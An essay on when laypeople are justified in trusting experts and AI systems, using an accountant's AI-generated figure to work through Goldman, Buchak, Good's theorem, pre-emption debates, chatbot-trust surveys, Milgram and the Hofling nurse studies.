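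Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. But a layperson who can't judge an expert's answers today presumably couldn't judge yesterday's either. Goldman answers that some claims become easy to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things probably knows something that others don't.

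For AI systems, this evidence ranges from excellent to nonexistent. A weather model's forecasts can be checked against the weather every day. Ruth built up a track record for the invoice system through her own work, and a client could ask to see it. But someone who asks a chatbot about history one day and a rash the next may never learn which answers were wrong. They will remember a long run of conversations in which nothing seemed to go wrong, which isn't a track record because they wouldn't have noticed most of the errors.

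### Whether laypeople can meet these standards

The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Goldman discusses, holds that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks most of the expert's evidence and could not evaluate it if she had it. If Hardwig is right, the distinction between Ruth and Maya applies only to accountants, and everyone else is in Maya's position.

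Goldman answers that a layperson may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. Ruth's client cannot follow the tax rules, but she can learn that Ruth compared forty figures with the invoices and found them right. Goldman's reply seems correct, and it shows that the client can meet the standard without verifying anything. She only needs some ground for trust that would probably have been different if Ruth or the system were unreliable.

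Critics have gone further and argued that using Goldman's five kinds of evidence itself takes expertise, such as knowing which credentials are worth having and which experts are really independent of each other. This is a fair complaint about arguments and credentials. It is weaker for interests, since people can find out who pays whom, and weaker still for predictions that have come true or failed in public. Laypeople can therefore meet the standard in some cases and not in others.

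Others would reject the standard altogether. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what others tell them, even without evidence about the speaker, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Levy, in *In trust we trust*, considers two betrayals in academic settings, one of them involving hoax papers submitted to journals, and argues that such cases should not make us less trusting, because acquiring knowledge depends on trust. This is a reasonable warning against general suspicion, but it helps the accountant less, as one of Goldman's examples shows. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, and it is reasonable to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You lose whatever right you had to take his word. The specialist has not seen the invoices, and once the accountant knows this,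 she is in much the same position.

It is also doubtful that a default right to believe people extends to chatbots. One defence of the default is that social norms make most speakers honest. Goldman suggests another, that children learn early that adults mostly talk about things they are in a position to know, such as a cat that both adult and child can see. Neither defence obviously applies to a language model.

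Sometimes a layperson has no relevant grounds for her trust, which makes it blind. This is not necessarily a criticism of her. A toddler trusts his dinner blindly too, and he would be worse off if he didn't.

### What users say about their own checking

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found almost no linear relationship between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they said they double-checked them. If trusting simply meant not questioning, people who trusted more should have checked less. The study surveyed 153 chatbot users, two thirds of whom used one daily. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and with a statement that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. About 37% agreed that they trusted the answers and 67% that they double-checked. The correlation between the two ratings was r = .01 (95%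 CI −.15 to .17), where −1 would mean that checking fell in perfect step with trust and 0 that there was no linear relationship.

One respondent wrote that they usually trust the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but always check the response. Nguyen would presumably say that this person relies on the chatbot without trusting it, at least in the unquestioning sense. The survey is therefore consistent with Nguyen's view, and it suggests that many people who say they trust a chatbot mean something milder than that, perhaps that they expect its answers to be mostly right.

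The correlation is also less secure than it looks. Five respondents gave the same rating to all ten items, which suggests that they were not reading them. Someone who ticks 5 throughout appears to trust the chatbot completely and to check everything it produces, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without those five respondents, the correlation was −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. Pyae reports that the finding survives, and the correlation is still not statistically significant, but the result is also consistent with a modest tendency for trusting users to check less. Pyae therefore claims only to have found no detectable association, and rules out a moderate or strong one.

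Single questions make weak relationships harder to detect. A person's answer to one question varies with her mood and how she reads it, and this noise usually pulls a correlation towards zero. If 60% of the variation in each rating reflected real differences between people (an assumption, since nobody measured it here), a true correlation of −.20 would show up as −.12. The trust question also asks about chatbots in general, whereas checking depends on the content. In the same survey, 68% said they always verify factual content, but only 37% said they always verify creative ideas. Two general ratings can't capture this difference, since someone may trust a chatbot to write birthday poems but check every date it gives her.

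Self-reports can overstate how often people check. Some people will say they check because they know they should, and others may count a quick reread as double-checking, though rereading an answer doesn't verify it. The sample consisted mostly of students, and about three quarters of respondents were in computing or engineering, so they may have heard more than most people about chatbots' mistakes.

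Islam and colleagues asked about trust and checking in a single question. They built a system that helps researchers review scientific literature. After a session of about fifteen minutes, 63 participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two gave a 4 or 5, 22 gave a 3, and 19 gave a 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept the summaries unchecked, even though the system was designed to require the user's approval at several points.

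That is an inference from a rating. No participant completed a full review or had a reputation at stake if a summary was wrong. A participant who gave a 4 might behave differently with her own name on the paper. People who expected the system to save them more time also tended to give higher ratings, so the rating may partly measure enthusiasm for AI. Still, fifteen minutes is very little time to acquire good grounds for trust, so if those 22 did mean what their ratings suggest, most were probably closer to Maya than to Ruth.

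Neither survey can settle that, because neither included a question about why people trusted the system. Ruth and Maya would give the same answers. Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment that could tell them apart. Researchers would measure users' trust, make the system better or worse, and then measure trust again. The size of the change would indicate how much of the trust was warranted. An accountant who was still working through her forty comparisons would soon trust a worsened system less, but Maya would trust it as much as before because she would still like the layout.

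## When it is reasonable to stop checking and defer to an expert

Ruth's forty comparisons without an error gave her good reason to trust the next figure, but they didn't make it certain, and she could have checked the invoices. Whether she should have depends on how much effort that would have taken and what losses it might have prevented.

### Faith as a decision to stop looking

Ruth filed the figure on faith, in the sense that she committed to act without looking for further evidence. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, adds that the act must be a risk, meaning that it will turn out worse than an alternative if the claim is false. Faith also means not examining evidence that is within reach. In one of Buchak's examples, a husband who has faith in his wife finds an envelope and leaves it shut, though he knows its contents will either support her fidelity or suggest an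 affair.

Faith in this sense is different from confidence. Ann and Erin have the same evidence about their friend Dan, both think it 90% likely that he will keep a secret, and both have the same amount to lose. Ann acts on faith when she tells him her secret straight away. Erin does not, because she first asks someone else about him and tells him hers after hearing good things.

A person can also have faith in a claim for one purpose and not for another. A driver may have faith that her car will start when she is going to work but, with the same evidence about the car, check the engine or arrange a second vehicle when she has to carry a donated organ to a hospital.

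A person can have faith and still be curious. Buchak's *Rational Faith and Justified Belief* describes a theologian who keeps studying theology but doesn't make her religious life depend on what she finds.

### Why free evidence never hurts

Leaving the envelope shut can still look irrational because of a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose someone can either choose now or look at some evidence first. Good proved that if looking takes no time, effort or money, it never lowers her expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Looking raises her expected utility if there is some chance that the evidence will change her choice for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces forerunners of the argument to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

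Let P(s) be the probability of a state of the world s, and u(A, s) the value of doing A in that state. Choosing now is worth

max over A of Σ P(s) × u(A, s)

and looking first is worth

Σ P(e) × [max over A of Σ P(s | e) × u(A, s)]

where e stands for each result she might see. The proof is short. She could always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, which would be worth exactly as much as choosing now. Picking the best act for each result is at least as good as that, and sometimes better.

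Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, mention three ordinary reasons for not gathering evidence: gathering it usually takes time and energy, the evidence may not bear on anything important, and people may misread it. Good's theorem doesn't count against any of these reasons.

Evidence can be relevant and still not worth gathering, as when Ann is deciding whether to tell Dan a secret. Suppose, using the values in Buchak's standard example, that telling Dan is worth 10 if he keeps the secret and 0 if he doesn't, while saying nothing is worth 1 either way. If Ann is 90% confident that he will keep it, telling him has an expected utility of 9, and she should stay quiet only if her confidence falls below 10%. For a bad report to lower it that far, the report would have to be more than 81 times as likely if Dan were a gossip as if he were discreet. Few acquaintances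 judge character that reliably. If asking around can't change what Ann does, it is worth nothing to her, and even a little effort is a good reason not to ask.

Checking can also do harm by causing delay. Someone who has to get ten badly injured people to hospital may have a van that probably works and no time to test it. If any delay would kill the injured people, stopping to test the van amounts to deciding against using it.

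### When a check pays for itself

The accountant faces a simple version of this choice, since she can file the figure now or check it first. Let p be the chance that the figure is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from filing a wrong figure, and c the cost of checking. On average a check saves p × d × L, so she should check if

p × d × L > c

Suppose one figure in ten is wrong (p = 0.10) and filing a wrong one costs £1,000 in penalties and corrections. Checking the largest invoices for half an hour costs £30 and would catch nine errors in ten. On average, the check saves 0.10 × 0.9 × £1,000 = £90, or £60 after its cost, so she should do it even though the figure is probably right.

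A more thorough check can be worse. If checking every invoice cost £150 and revealed every error, on average it would save £100 and she would lose £50 overall.

With the half-hour check, the break-even value of p is 30/900, or one in thirty. A rule that goes back to Laplace puts the chance of an error after n clean trials at 1/(n + 2), for someone who began with no idea of the error rate. After forty clean comparisons, that is 1/42, or about 2.4%. Checking the next figure would save Ruth about £21 on average and cost £30, so by this rough estimate she was right to file it. After ten clean comparisons, her estimate would have been 1/12, and she should have kept checking.

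The rule leaves out the possibility that she changes a correct figure to a wrong one. It also leaves out what she learns about the system from checking, which matters if she is going to use it for thirty more clients. Early checks are therefore worth more than the formula implies.

### What the specialist's word is worth

Suppose the specialist looks at some of the invoices and says the figure is fine. He passes 95% of right figures and 20% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 figures, he passes 855 of the 900 that are right and 20 of the 100 that are wrong. So 20 of the 875 figures he passes are wrong, and p falls from 0.10 to about 0.023. A check would now save about £21 on average but cost £30, so it is reasonable for the accountant to stop checking.

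The result depends heavily on how many wrong figures he passes.

| Share of wrong figures he calls "fine" | p after he says "fine" | Value of checking, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.023 | −£9 |
| 80% | 0.086 | £47 |
| 95% (the same as for right figures) | 0.10 | £60 |

The bottom row describes a specialist who hasn't seen the invoices, so his word adds no information. She should still check if the specialist passes more than about 29% of wrong figures.

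When the specialist who passes 80% of wrong figures says "fine", the probability that the figure is wrong, p, falls a little. But she should check the figure either way, so his opinion is worth nothing to her in deciding whether to check. The specialist who passes only 20% is worth about £8 a figure to her, because seven times out of eight he saves her from a check that would have lost £9.

All of them might use the same words in the same tone. She can learn more by asking what he looked at.

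### Better systems and larger losses

As AI systems improve, p falls for many tasks. If it fell from 0.10 to 0.02, the half-hour check would save £18 and cost £30. The accountant could then stop checking without needing the specialist's word to justify it.

The same improvement may not be enough when more is at stake. Suppose a bank will use the accounts to decide on a large loan, and a wrong figure would cost £50,000. With p at 0.02, the check saves £900 on average, and it remains worth doing until p falls below one in 1,500. The driver checks the engine for the same reason when she is carrying an organ. A person who says "it's hardly ever wrong" has told us about p, but we also need to know L to decide whether to stop checking.

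Better systems may also change the other quantities. People tend to give more important work to systems that have done well, which raises L. The mistakes that remain could also be harder to find, which would lower d. If p halved to 0.05 but d fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the check would save £25 and no longer be worth its £30 cost, although one figure in twenty would still be wrong. The sensible response then is to look for a better check. Software might do this cheaply, for example by matching the invoices against the client's bank statements. If that cost £2 and found as many errors as the half-hour check, it would pay for itself even with p at 0.02.

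### Giving extra weight to the worst case

Under expected utility theory, a 2% chance of losing £1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of £20. Buchak thinks rational people may give the worst outcomes more weight than the theory does. If she is right, Good's theorem does not hold for everyone, and some people may reasonably turn down free evidence.

Campbell-Moore and Salow illustrate this with a lottery of a hundred tickets. The safe option pays $1,000 whichever ticket is drawn. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. Their cautious chooser starts from the worst outcome and adds each further gain, weighted by the square of its probability, which makes good outcomes count for less. The risky option is then worth about $990 to her, so she takes the safe one.

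Suppose she could first find out whether her ticket was among the first eleven. If it was, the risky option would be worth about $1,650 to her and she would switch. If it wasn't, both options would pay the same. Finding out first is therefore equivalent to taking the risky option, which she doesn't want, so she prefers not to know.

Caution gives the accountant more reason to check the invoices. Suppose the better specialist has said "fine" and checking loses £9 by expected utility. By the squaring method, filing the figure unchecked is as bad as a certain loss of about £45, while checking is as bad as a certain loss of about £35, so a cautious accountant should check. Caution is a reason to avoid evidence mainly when the evidence is likely to mislead, and invoices rarely mislead accountants about their total.

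### Objections to Buchak

Howard-Snyder and McKaughan (2022), in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, accept much of Buchak's account of faith but reject the idea that faith requires closing oneself to further evidence. A husband can be committed to his marriage and still be willing to open an envelope containing evidence about his wife and act on what he finds. He may open it because he has faith and expects it to vindicate her. They argue that he can have the benefits of commitment, such as not putting his marriage on hold whenever a doubt arises, without deciding in advance to ignore what he might learn.

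This seems right about how people use the word. It is a weaker objection to Buchak's account of when to stop searching, because someone can be open to evidence and still think it would take too much effort to gather. Ruth might gladly read an invoice left on her desk and still be right not to spend half an hour looking for mistakes.

Howard-Snyder and McKaughan also point out that Buchak's original definition mentions only preferences about acts, so someone could satisfy it without caring whether the claim is true, or while flatly disbelieving it. Her later definition requires that the person care about the claim, be uncertain of it, and be willing to follow through on the risky act even after receiving evidence against the claim. That willingness may be admirable in a spouse, but in an accountant it looks more like what Joan did when she saw that the figure was three times last year's and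 filed it anyway.

Another objection to the checking rule is that many people can't put a number on how likely a claim is, and some refuse to try. But the rule doesn't require a precise number. The accountant probably can't say whether p is 0.08 or 0.12, but both are well above the break-even point of one in thirty. When her best guess is close to that point, whether she checks makes little difference on average.

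### Depending on people who know more

Everything so far assumes that the accountant can find errors herself, but her client probably can't. If half an hour of reading would reveal one error in twenty to him, it would save £5 on average, so he would do better to defer to her and spend the time on his own business.

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that most people depend on experts for most of what they believe. He thinks such beliefs can still be rational if the person has good reasons to believe that someone else has the evidence. His best example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number. If rational belief required people to work everything out for themselves,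 hardly any of the 99 could rationally believe their own paper.

Hardwig concludes that where expert opinion exists, a rational layperson ought not to make up his own mind. He may raise objections, but he has to let the experts judge them, even if an objection still seems good to him afterwards. For example, a patient should not diagnose himself after reading a little about his symptoms. He can ask other doctors about his doctor, but then he depends on them instead.

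Hardwig accepts some reasons for refusing to defer. The expert may have an interest in the outcome, may be lying or covering for colleagues, or may be giving in to pressure from others in the field. He thinks these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument themselves.

Hardwig also requires that a chain of people who rely on each other end with someone who has the evidence. Suppose the client relies on the accountant, who relies on the specialist, who relies on the system's good reputation. None of them has looked at the invoices. Only the system has processed them, and its reading of them is in doubt. Hardwig's argument therefore gives the client no reason to believe the system's figure, however competent everyone in the chain may be.

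### Letting the expert's judgement replace one's own

When the accountant has an opinion of her own and an expert disagrees, the pre-emption view holds that she should defer to his judgement rather than weigh it against hers. Joseph Raz developed this view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief. In *Epistemic Authority*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski argues that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that replaces a person's other reasons and "is not simply added to them". She compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the light is red, and although she knows she is late, she doesn't weigh that against the risk of a fine.

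Raz argues mainly from track records. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a layperson manages 70%, and their mistakes are independent. The expert alone will be right on 28.5% of the questions and the layperson alone on 3.5%, so they will disagree on 32%. If the layperson always adopts the expert's answer, she will be right 95% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a quarter of their disagreements, choosing them by how stubborn she feels, she will be right only about 89% of the time.

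Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which people and rats predict whether a light will flash red or green. If green comes up 75% of the time, people tend to predict green 75% of the time, which makes them right on about 62.5% of flashes. Rats always choose green and are right on 75%.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that the layperson could get the same 95% by weighing both opinions. She would count the expert's opinion as much stronger evidence than her own and follow him every time. The track-record argument shows that she should follow him, but not that she should set her own reasons aside.

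Weighing her own opinion with the expert's can work better than setting it aside, because she learns when to be less sure. With the same numbers, the expert is wrong about 2% of the time when the two agree and about 11% when they disagree. Suppose the questions are about figures like the accountant's, with £1,000 at stake and the £30 check available. Checking would save about £20 when they agree and £98 when they disagree, so she should check only the disagreements. If she set her own opinion aside, she would put the chance of error at 5% every time and wouldn't know which figures most needed a check.

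### Absurd claims and replaced reasons

Lackey's other objections concern cases where an authority is badly wrong. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no grounds left for rejecting the claim, and it's unclear how it could even seem absurd to her. Cult members could also count as rational, since their beliefs survive reflection that the cult itself has shaped. And someone who stops believing an authority may find that she has gathered little evidence of her own.

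Zagzebski answers with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient trusts the doctor's authority less than her own belief that this is too many, so she may stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is then just weighing the doctor's word against everything else she knows. A patient who follows her doctor's advice except when it is highly doubtful will also do better than one who always follows it.

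Constantin and Grundmann, two later defenders of the view, revised it in a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*. They say that an expert's belief gives a layperson a reason to agree, and also a reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated her own evidence. She should then stop relying on that evidence directly. Philosophers call this undercutting. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of a man who sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but he can no longer tell from their appearance.

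Grundmann also argues that the expert's word replaces only reasons that belong to the expert's domain, and that expertise depends on a method as well as a subject. An astronomer is much better than a layperson at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing that it is in the sky. A layperson can therefore reject some claims that seem absurd on grounds outside the expert's domain. Grundmann accepts that she will have to believe others, and he thinks this is often correct. For example, if a rope fits tightly round the equator and someone adds twelve metres to it, most people expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but the gap would be about 1.9 metres all the way round.

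These replies work better for the pills case than for the pastor case, because the pastor is wrong about the very subject in which he is supposed to be an expert. Lackey has since argued in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* that the modified views also have serious problems. An expert who means harm has the most to gain from a listener who has set aside her own reasons.

Pre-emption, the view that an expert's belief should replace a layperson's own reasons, also faces a problem when the two already agree. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) considers a layperson who already holds the expert's belief, perhaps for the same reasons. It seems odd that she should discard good reasons on learning that an expert shares them. Some defenders answer that trusting an authority means lowering one's guard, and so giving up one's own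 reasons even as a backup. Jäger's *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism* argues that this doesn't support pre-emption. Arnon Keren accepts that experts give pre-emptive reasons, but his *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) denies that an account of political authority can explain why it is rational to believe experts.

Much of the dispute depends on whether the expert has already used the layperson's evidence. The calculation in favour of weighing assumed that their mistakes were independent. Suppose instead that everything the layperson knows is already part of the expert's judgement. She might then agree with him 72% of the time whether he is right or wrong, and still be right on 70% of questions. She could learn nothing from her agreement about whether he had made a mistake, and could ignore her own opinion without losing anything. Constantin and Grundmann's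 argument works well in this situation, but not when the specialist hasn't seen the invoices, because he can't have taken them into account.

### Overruling an expert and asking for a check

The pre-emption view, even if correct, doesn't imply that a layperson should stop checking. It is about what she should believe given the evidence she has, and a check would give her new evidence.

If an expert is right 95% of the time and a layperson's own opinion adds nothing to his, she would be foolish to overrule him. But if a wrong answer would lose her £1,000, a £30 check that finds nine errors in ten saves £45 on average, so she should ask for one. She can defer to him completely about what is most likely true and still want his answer checked, just as a patient can ask for a second opinion before an operation without claiming to know more than the surgeon.

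This is compatible with nearly everything Hardwig says. He objects to laypeople settling questions by their own casual inquiry, and he describes asking one doctor about another as normal. The client who can't read a tax return can ask a second accountant to check it. That will cost more than checking it himself, but d will be far higher.

Experts sometimes take a request for a check as a claim that they are wrong. The accountant can make this less likely by asking the specialist which cases the system gets wrong and how she could test for them. A competent specialist should be able to answer.

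In Lackey's alternative to pre-emption, an expert is an adviser whose word is evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way, and they would have little to do if an expert's word settled the matter. An adviser must also be able to answer questions. Lackey describes Matilda, an experienced oncologist whose colleague Nancy reviewed a patient's scans on Matilda's day off. Nancy tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda passes it on to the patient as a flat statement. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda may well know that it is. But Lackey argues that Matilda shouldn't flatly assert it as an expert, because she couldn't tell the patient what the scans showed if he asked.

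### Knowing the field and knowing the system

Matilda knows a lot about cancer but almost nothing about this patient's scans. The specialist is in a similar position with the figure, except that Nancy had at least seen the scans.

By Grundmann's definition, one person is an expert relative to another if she judges more reliably about a domain, using its methods and the relevant input. For the accountant's figure, the relevant input is the client's invoices. A professor of machine learning could explain why systems of this kind misread tables without knowing how often this supplier's current version misreads a builder's handwritten receipts. Even a specialist who knows that error rate can't tell the accountant whether this figure is one of the errors.

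The accountant knows which expenses this year's tax rules allow, and the specialist may not. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), a blog post, criticises Grundmann's way of describing experts and laypeople because it fits too easily with the idea of a natural hierarchy of intelligence. Any single ranking of the accountant and the specialist would be misleading, because she should defer to him about how the system works and he should defer to her about whether the director's holiday is a business expense. Neither can say much about whether the total is right until someone opens the invoices, and a junior bookkeeper who had spent half an hour on the invoices would be a better person to ask.

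## How an expert's presence quiets doubt

The accountant would learn more from a bookkeeper who had read the invoices, but she might naturally ask the specialist instead, because he is the only person she sees from the company that built the system. If he seems relaxed about the figure, she may relax too.

### Judging a system by its staff

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that people in modern societies depend on expert systems, such as medicine and banking, which they can't inspect for themselves. Their trust therefore rests partly on faith. They sometimes meet someone who represents the system, such as a doctor or a bank clerk, and Giddens called these meetings access points. The representative has to come across as trustworthy and reliable, because laypeople have little else to judge the system by.

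Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but they can see whether the cabin crew look worried. In turbulence, the crew's calm is reasonable evidence that the plane is safe, because they have flown through a lot of turbulence and would probably behave differently if something were badly wrong. Their calm is not evidence about a hidden crack in a turbine blade. Similarly, the specialist's calm is not evidence that the figure is right, because he hasn't seen the invoices. His employer may also have trained him to look calm.

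### When a doctor vouches for the AI

*Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* (Berger, Håland and Solbjør, 2025) uses Giddens's theory to interpret interviews with 18 Norwegian men aged 59 to 79 with low-grade or low-risk prostate cancer. All had agreed to let their hospital use an AI tool that analyses MRI scans.

They mostly cared more about what the staff thought of the tool than about how it worked. One man, called Ottar in the study, said he had no basis for questioning experts. If they used the tool, had experience with it and trusted it, that was fine with him. Trust in technology, he said, "really comes down to trust in the person". He also wanted staff to translate AI into language he could understand and so "create a feeling of safety". Another man, William, would have believed more in AI if someone he trusted had recommended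 it, but he expected that person to give reasons.

The men had grounds for trusting the staff. Benjamin had been to three other hospitals, for a hernia, a knee joint and a shoulder, and was very satisfied. His experience is good evidence about surgeons, and perhaps about how carefully Norwegian hospitals choose their equipment, but it's hardly evidence about software that reads prostate scans. If he trusts the software because he was satisfied with his earlier care, he is making the same mistake as Ines, who trusted a system to handle foreign tax rules because it had handled shops' invoices well.

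Ottar's condition that the doctors have experience with the tool is more promising. A doctor who has compared its readings with biopsy results knows something about how often it is wrong, and a patient who relies on her relies indirectly on that knowledge. But a doctor who has used it every day for a year without checking its readings may know no more about its errors than the patient does.

The men were still unwilling to accept an AI diagnosis without a human second opinion, even though they expected AI to become better than doctors at reading scans, if it wasn't already. Christian thought it could be "scary if the computer decides by itself" and wanted someone to double-check. Johan would have treated an AI diagnosis as a suggestion, because he worried that there might be a factor nobody had considered. The men were more willing to let an unsupervised system diagnose a broken bone, since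 a mistake there would do less harm.

They also wanted a doctor involved so that they could hold someone responsible. Tobias said that if the machine made a mistake, there would be nobody to blame. These two reasons require different things of the doctor. She can take responsibility by signing a report without looking at the scan, but she can only find the machine's mistakes if she reads the scan herself. A patient who hears that "a doctor is involved" doesn't know whether she read the scan or only signed the report.

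Eighteen interviews can show what reasons people give but not how common those reasons are. Several of the men knew little about AI or how the hospital had used it in their own diagnosis, and the interviews were part of the same research project as the tool. When Thomas said he had felt safe because of how the staff treated him, it was the interviewer who suggested that they had been reassuring, and Thomas agreed. Berger and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that Giddens treats the experience of modern life as much the same for everyone and overlooks gender, race and class. That is a fair worry about access points, since a manner that reassures Thomas might not reassure a patient whom doctors have often ignored.

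### Whether the expert has to be in the room

The Norwegian men had met their doctors. Other researchers have tested whether an expert can influence people who never meet him.

*Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk* (Engelmann, Capra and colleagues, 2009) reports brain scans of 24 people, most of them students, taken while they chose between a certain payment and a lottery. The lottery paid 1,000 units of experimental money, worth $16, with a probability that ranged from 1% to 99%. Each person made 224 choices, and for half of these the screen showed which option the economist Charles Noussair recommended. None of the participants knew Noussair, who co-wrote the paper, but they had read about his degrees, publications and consulting for NASA and the Federal Reserve.

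The expert's advice was poor for anyone trying to maximize their average winnings. He recommended the certain payment whenever it was at least 200 units, so he would have taken a certain 500 over an 80% chance of 1,000, which is worth 800 on average.

The participants' choices matched his advice 72.8% of the time when they could see it and 64.1% of the time when they couldn't. The advice therefore changed about nine choices in a hundred, and most of the agreement would have happened without it.

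The scans showed a larger difference. Activity in several brain regions rose and fell with the value of the lottery when people had no advice, but the researchers found no significant relationship when people had advice. They concluded that people "offload" some of the work of valuing their options onto the expert.

This is suggestive, but with only 24 people, a relationship can become too weak to detect and still exist. The participants also don't seem to have saved any time, since the averages that Engelmann and colleagues report show about 3.5 seconds per choice with or without advice. They may have spent some of that time thinking about Noussair, because brain regions associated with thinking about other people's beliefs were more active when his advice was on the screen. Nobody received the same advice from a non-expert, so the experiment can't show whether his expertise mattered.

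In *Regional Brain Changes Occurring during Disobedience to “Experts” in Financial Decision-Making*, Suen, Brown and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 42 people who played a stock-buying game for real money. Some believed their advice came from a financial expert with over 20 years' experience, whom they never saw. The others believed it came from the student running the scans, who deliberately dressed casually. Everyone received the same advice, which was always right at the start and always wrong by the end.

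Both groups followed the advice less as it got worse, but the group with the supposed expert followed it for longer. The overall difference was small, about 30% of the trials with advice compared with 27%. It might have been slightly larger if the researchers hadn't excluded one person in the expert group, who reported simply following the advice without trying to judge the stocks.

Here the absent expert had more influence than the student who was present. An impressive description can evidently be enough to influence people, at least for small bets.

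Physical presence mattered much more in the obedience experiments that psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962. *The Perils of Obedience* describes the standard version, in which a volunteer read word pairs to a "learner" and gave him a stronger electric shock after each mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. He grunted, demanded to leave, screamed, and finally stopped answering. Whenever the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue.

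*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results of all 23 versions of Milgram's experiment, using his original records. With the experimenter in the room and the learner shouting from next door, 25 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts. When the experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone, only 9 of 40 did. When he left recorded instructions instead, 15 of 40 did, though the difference between the telephone and the recording could easily be chance. Bringing the learner closer also reduced obedience. When the learner sat in the same room, 16 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts, and when volunteers had to hold his hand on the shock plate, 12 did.

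Haslam and colleagues also combined 21 of the versions, with 740 volunteers in all. Forty-six per cent obeyed to the end when the experimenter stayed in the room throughout, and 33% when he left. Distance still made a difference after they allowed for the other ways the versions varied, but explicit orders to increase the shocks mattered more. When somebody gave such orders, 49% went to the end, compared with 12% when nobody did.

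Some volunteers who took their orders by telephone gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered and assured him that they were following his instructions. When a volunteer had refused to go on, the experimenter could often get him to resume by coming back into the room. His return probably gave the volunteer no new reason to think that the shocks were safe. His presence seems to have changed what people would do in front of him more than what they believed.

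These results are open to some doubt. Many volunteers apparently suspected that the shocks weren't real, and Haslam and colleagues could not take this into account. Recordings also show that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than the published method allowed.

### Noticing a problem and going ahead

Milgram's experimenter gave orders as well as reassurance, whereas the specialist only tells the accountant that she can rely on the figure. When volunteers worried about the learner, the experimenter did not go to check on the learner but told them that the shocks might be painful but weren't dangerous.

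A volunteer whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi saw a sign that something was wrong when the learner stopped answering. He asked the experimenter four times to look in on the learner, saying, "All you have to do is look in the door." The check would have taken a few seconds, but the experimenter refused because the experiment had started. Prozi continued to 450 volts, and Milgram's totals include him among the obedient volunteers.

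Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, heard the same reassurance and rejected it. She told the experimenter that she thought continuing the shocks was dangerous, and she refused to go past 210 volts. Perhaps her work had given her the confidence to disagree. A single case can't establish that, but two experiments with nurses also suggest it.

In a study published in 1966 by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger telephoned nurses on their wards, said he was a doctor, and asked them to urgently give a patient an unfamiliar drug at twice the maximum dose on the label. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was a harmless fake, before the researchers stopped them.

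Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of the nurses who obeyed had noticed the overdose and assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Like Joan when she saw that her client's expenses had tripled, they had a sign of error and let someone's standing outweigh it. The rest missed what was on the label. The doctor's authority may not explain that, because busy nurses may also misread labels when no doctor is on the telephone. One would need to know how often that happens to judge whether the doctor's authority contributed.

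Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 and got almost the opposite result. Their caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, which should have made him harder to refuse. But he ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards.

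According to one explanation in Simply Psychology, nurses who knew what an overdose of the drug would do found it easier to justify refusing. On this view, knowledge helps people recognise an error and gives them something to say to the doctor. Talking to a colleague could do both too. Because Rank and Jacobson changed the drug and let the nurses consult each other in the same experiment, nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Eleven years had also passed, and nurses may have become less deferential in the meantime.

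The accountant knows the tax rules, as the nurses knew Valium, but she is less familiar with how the system reads handwriting, so on that subject she is more like a nurse with an unfamiliar drug.

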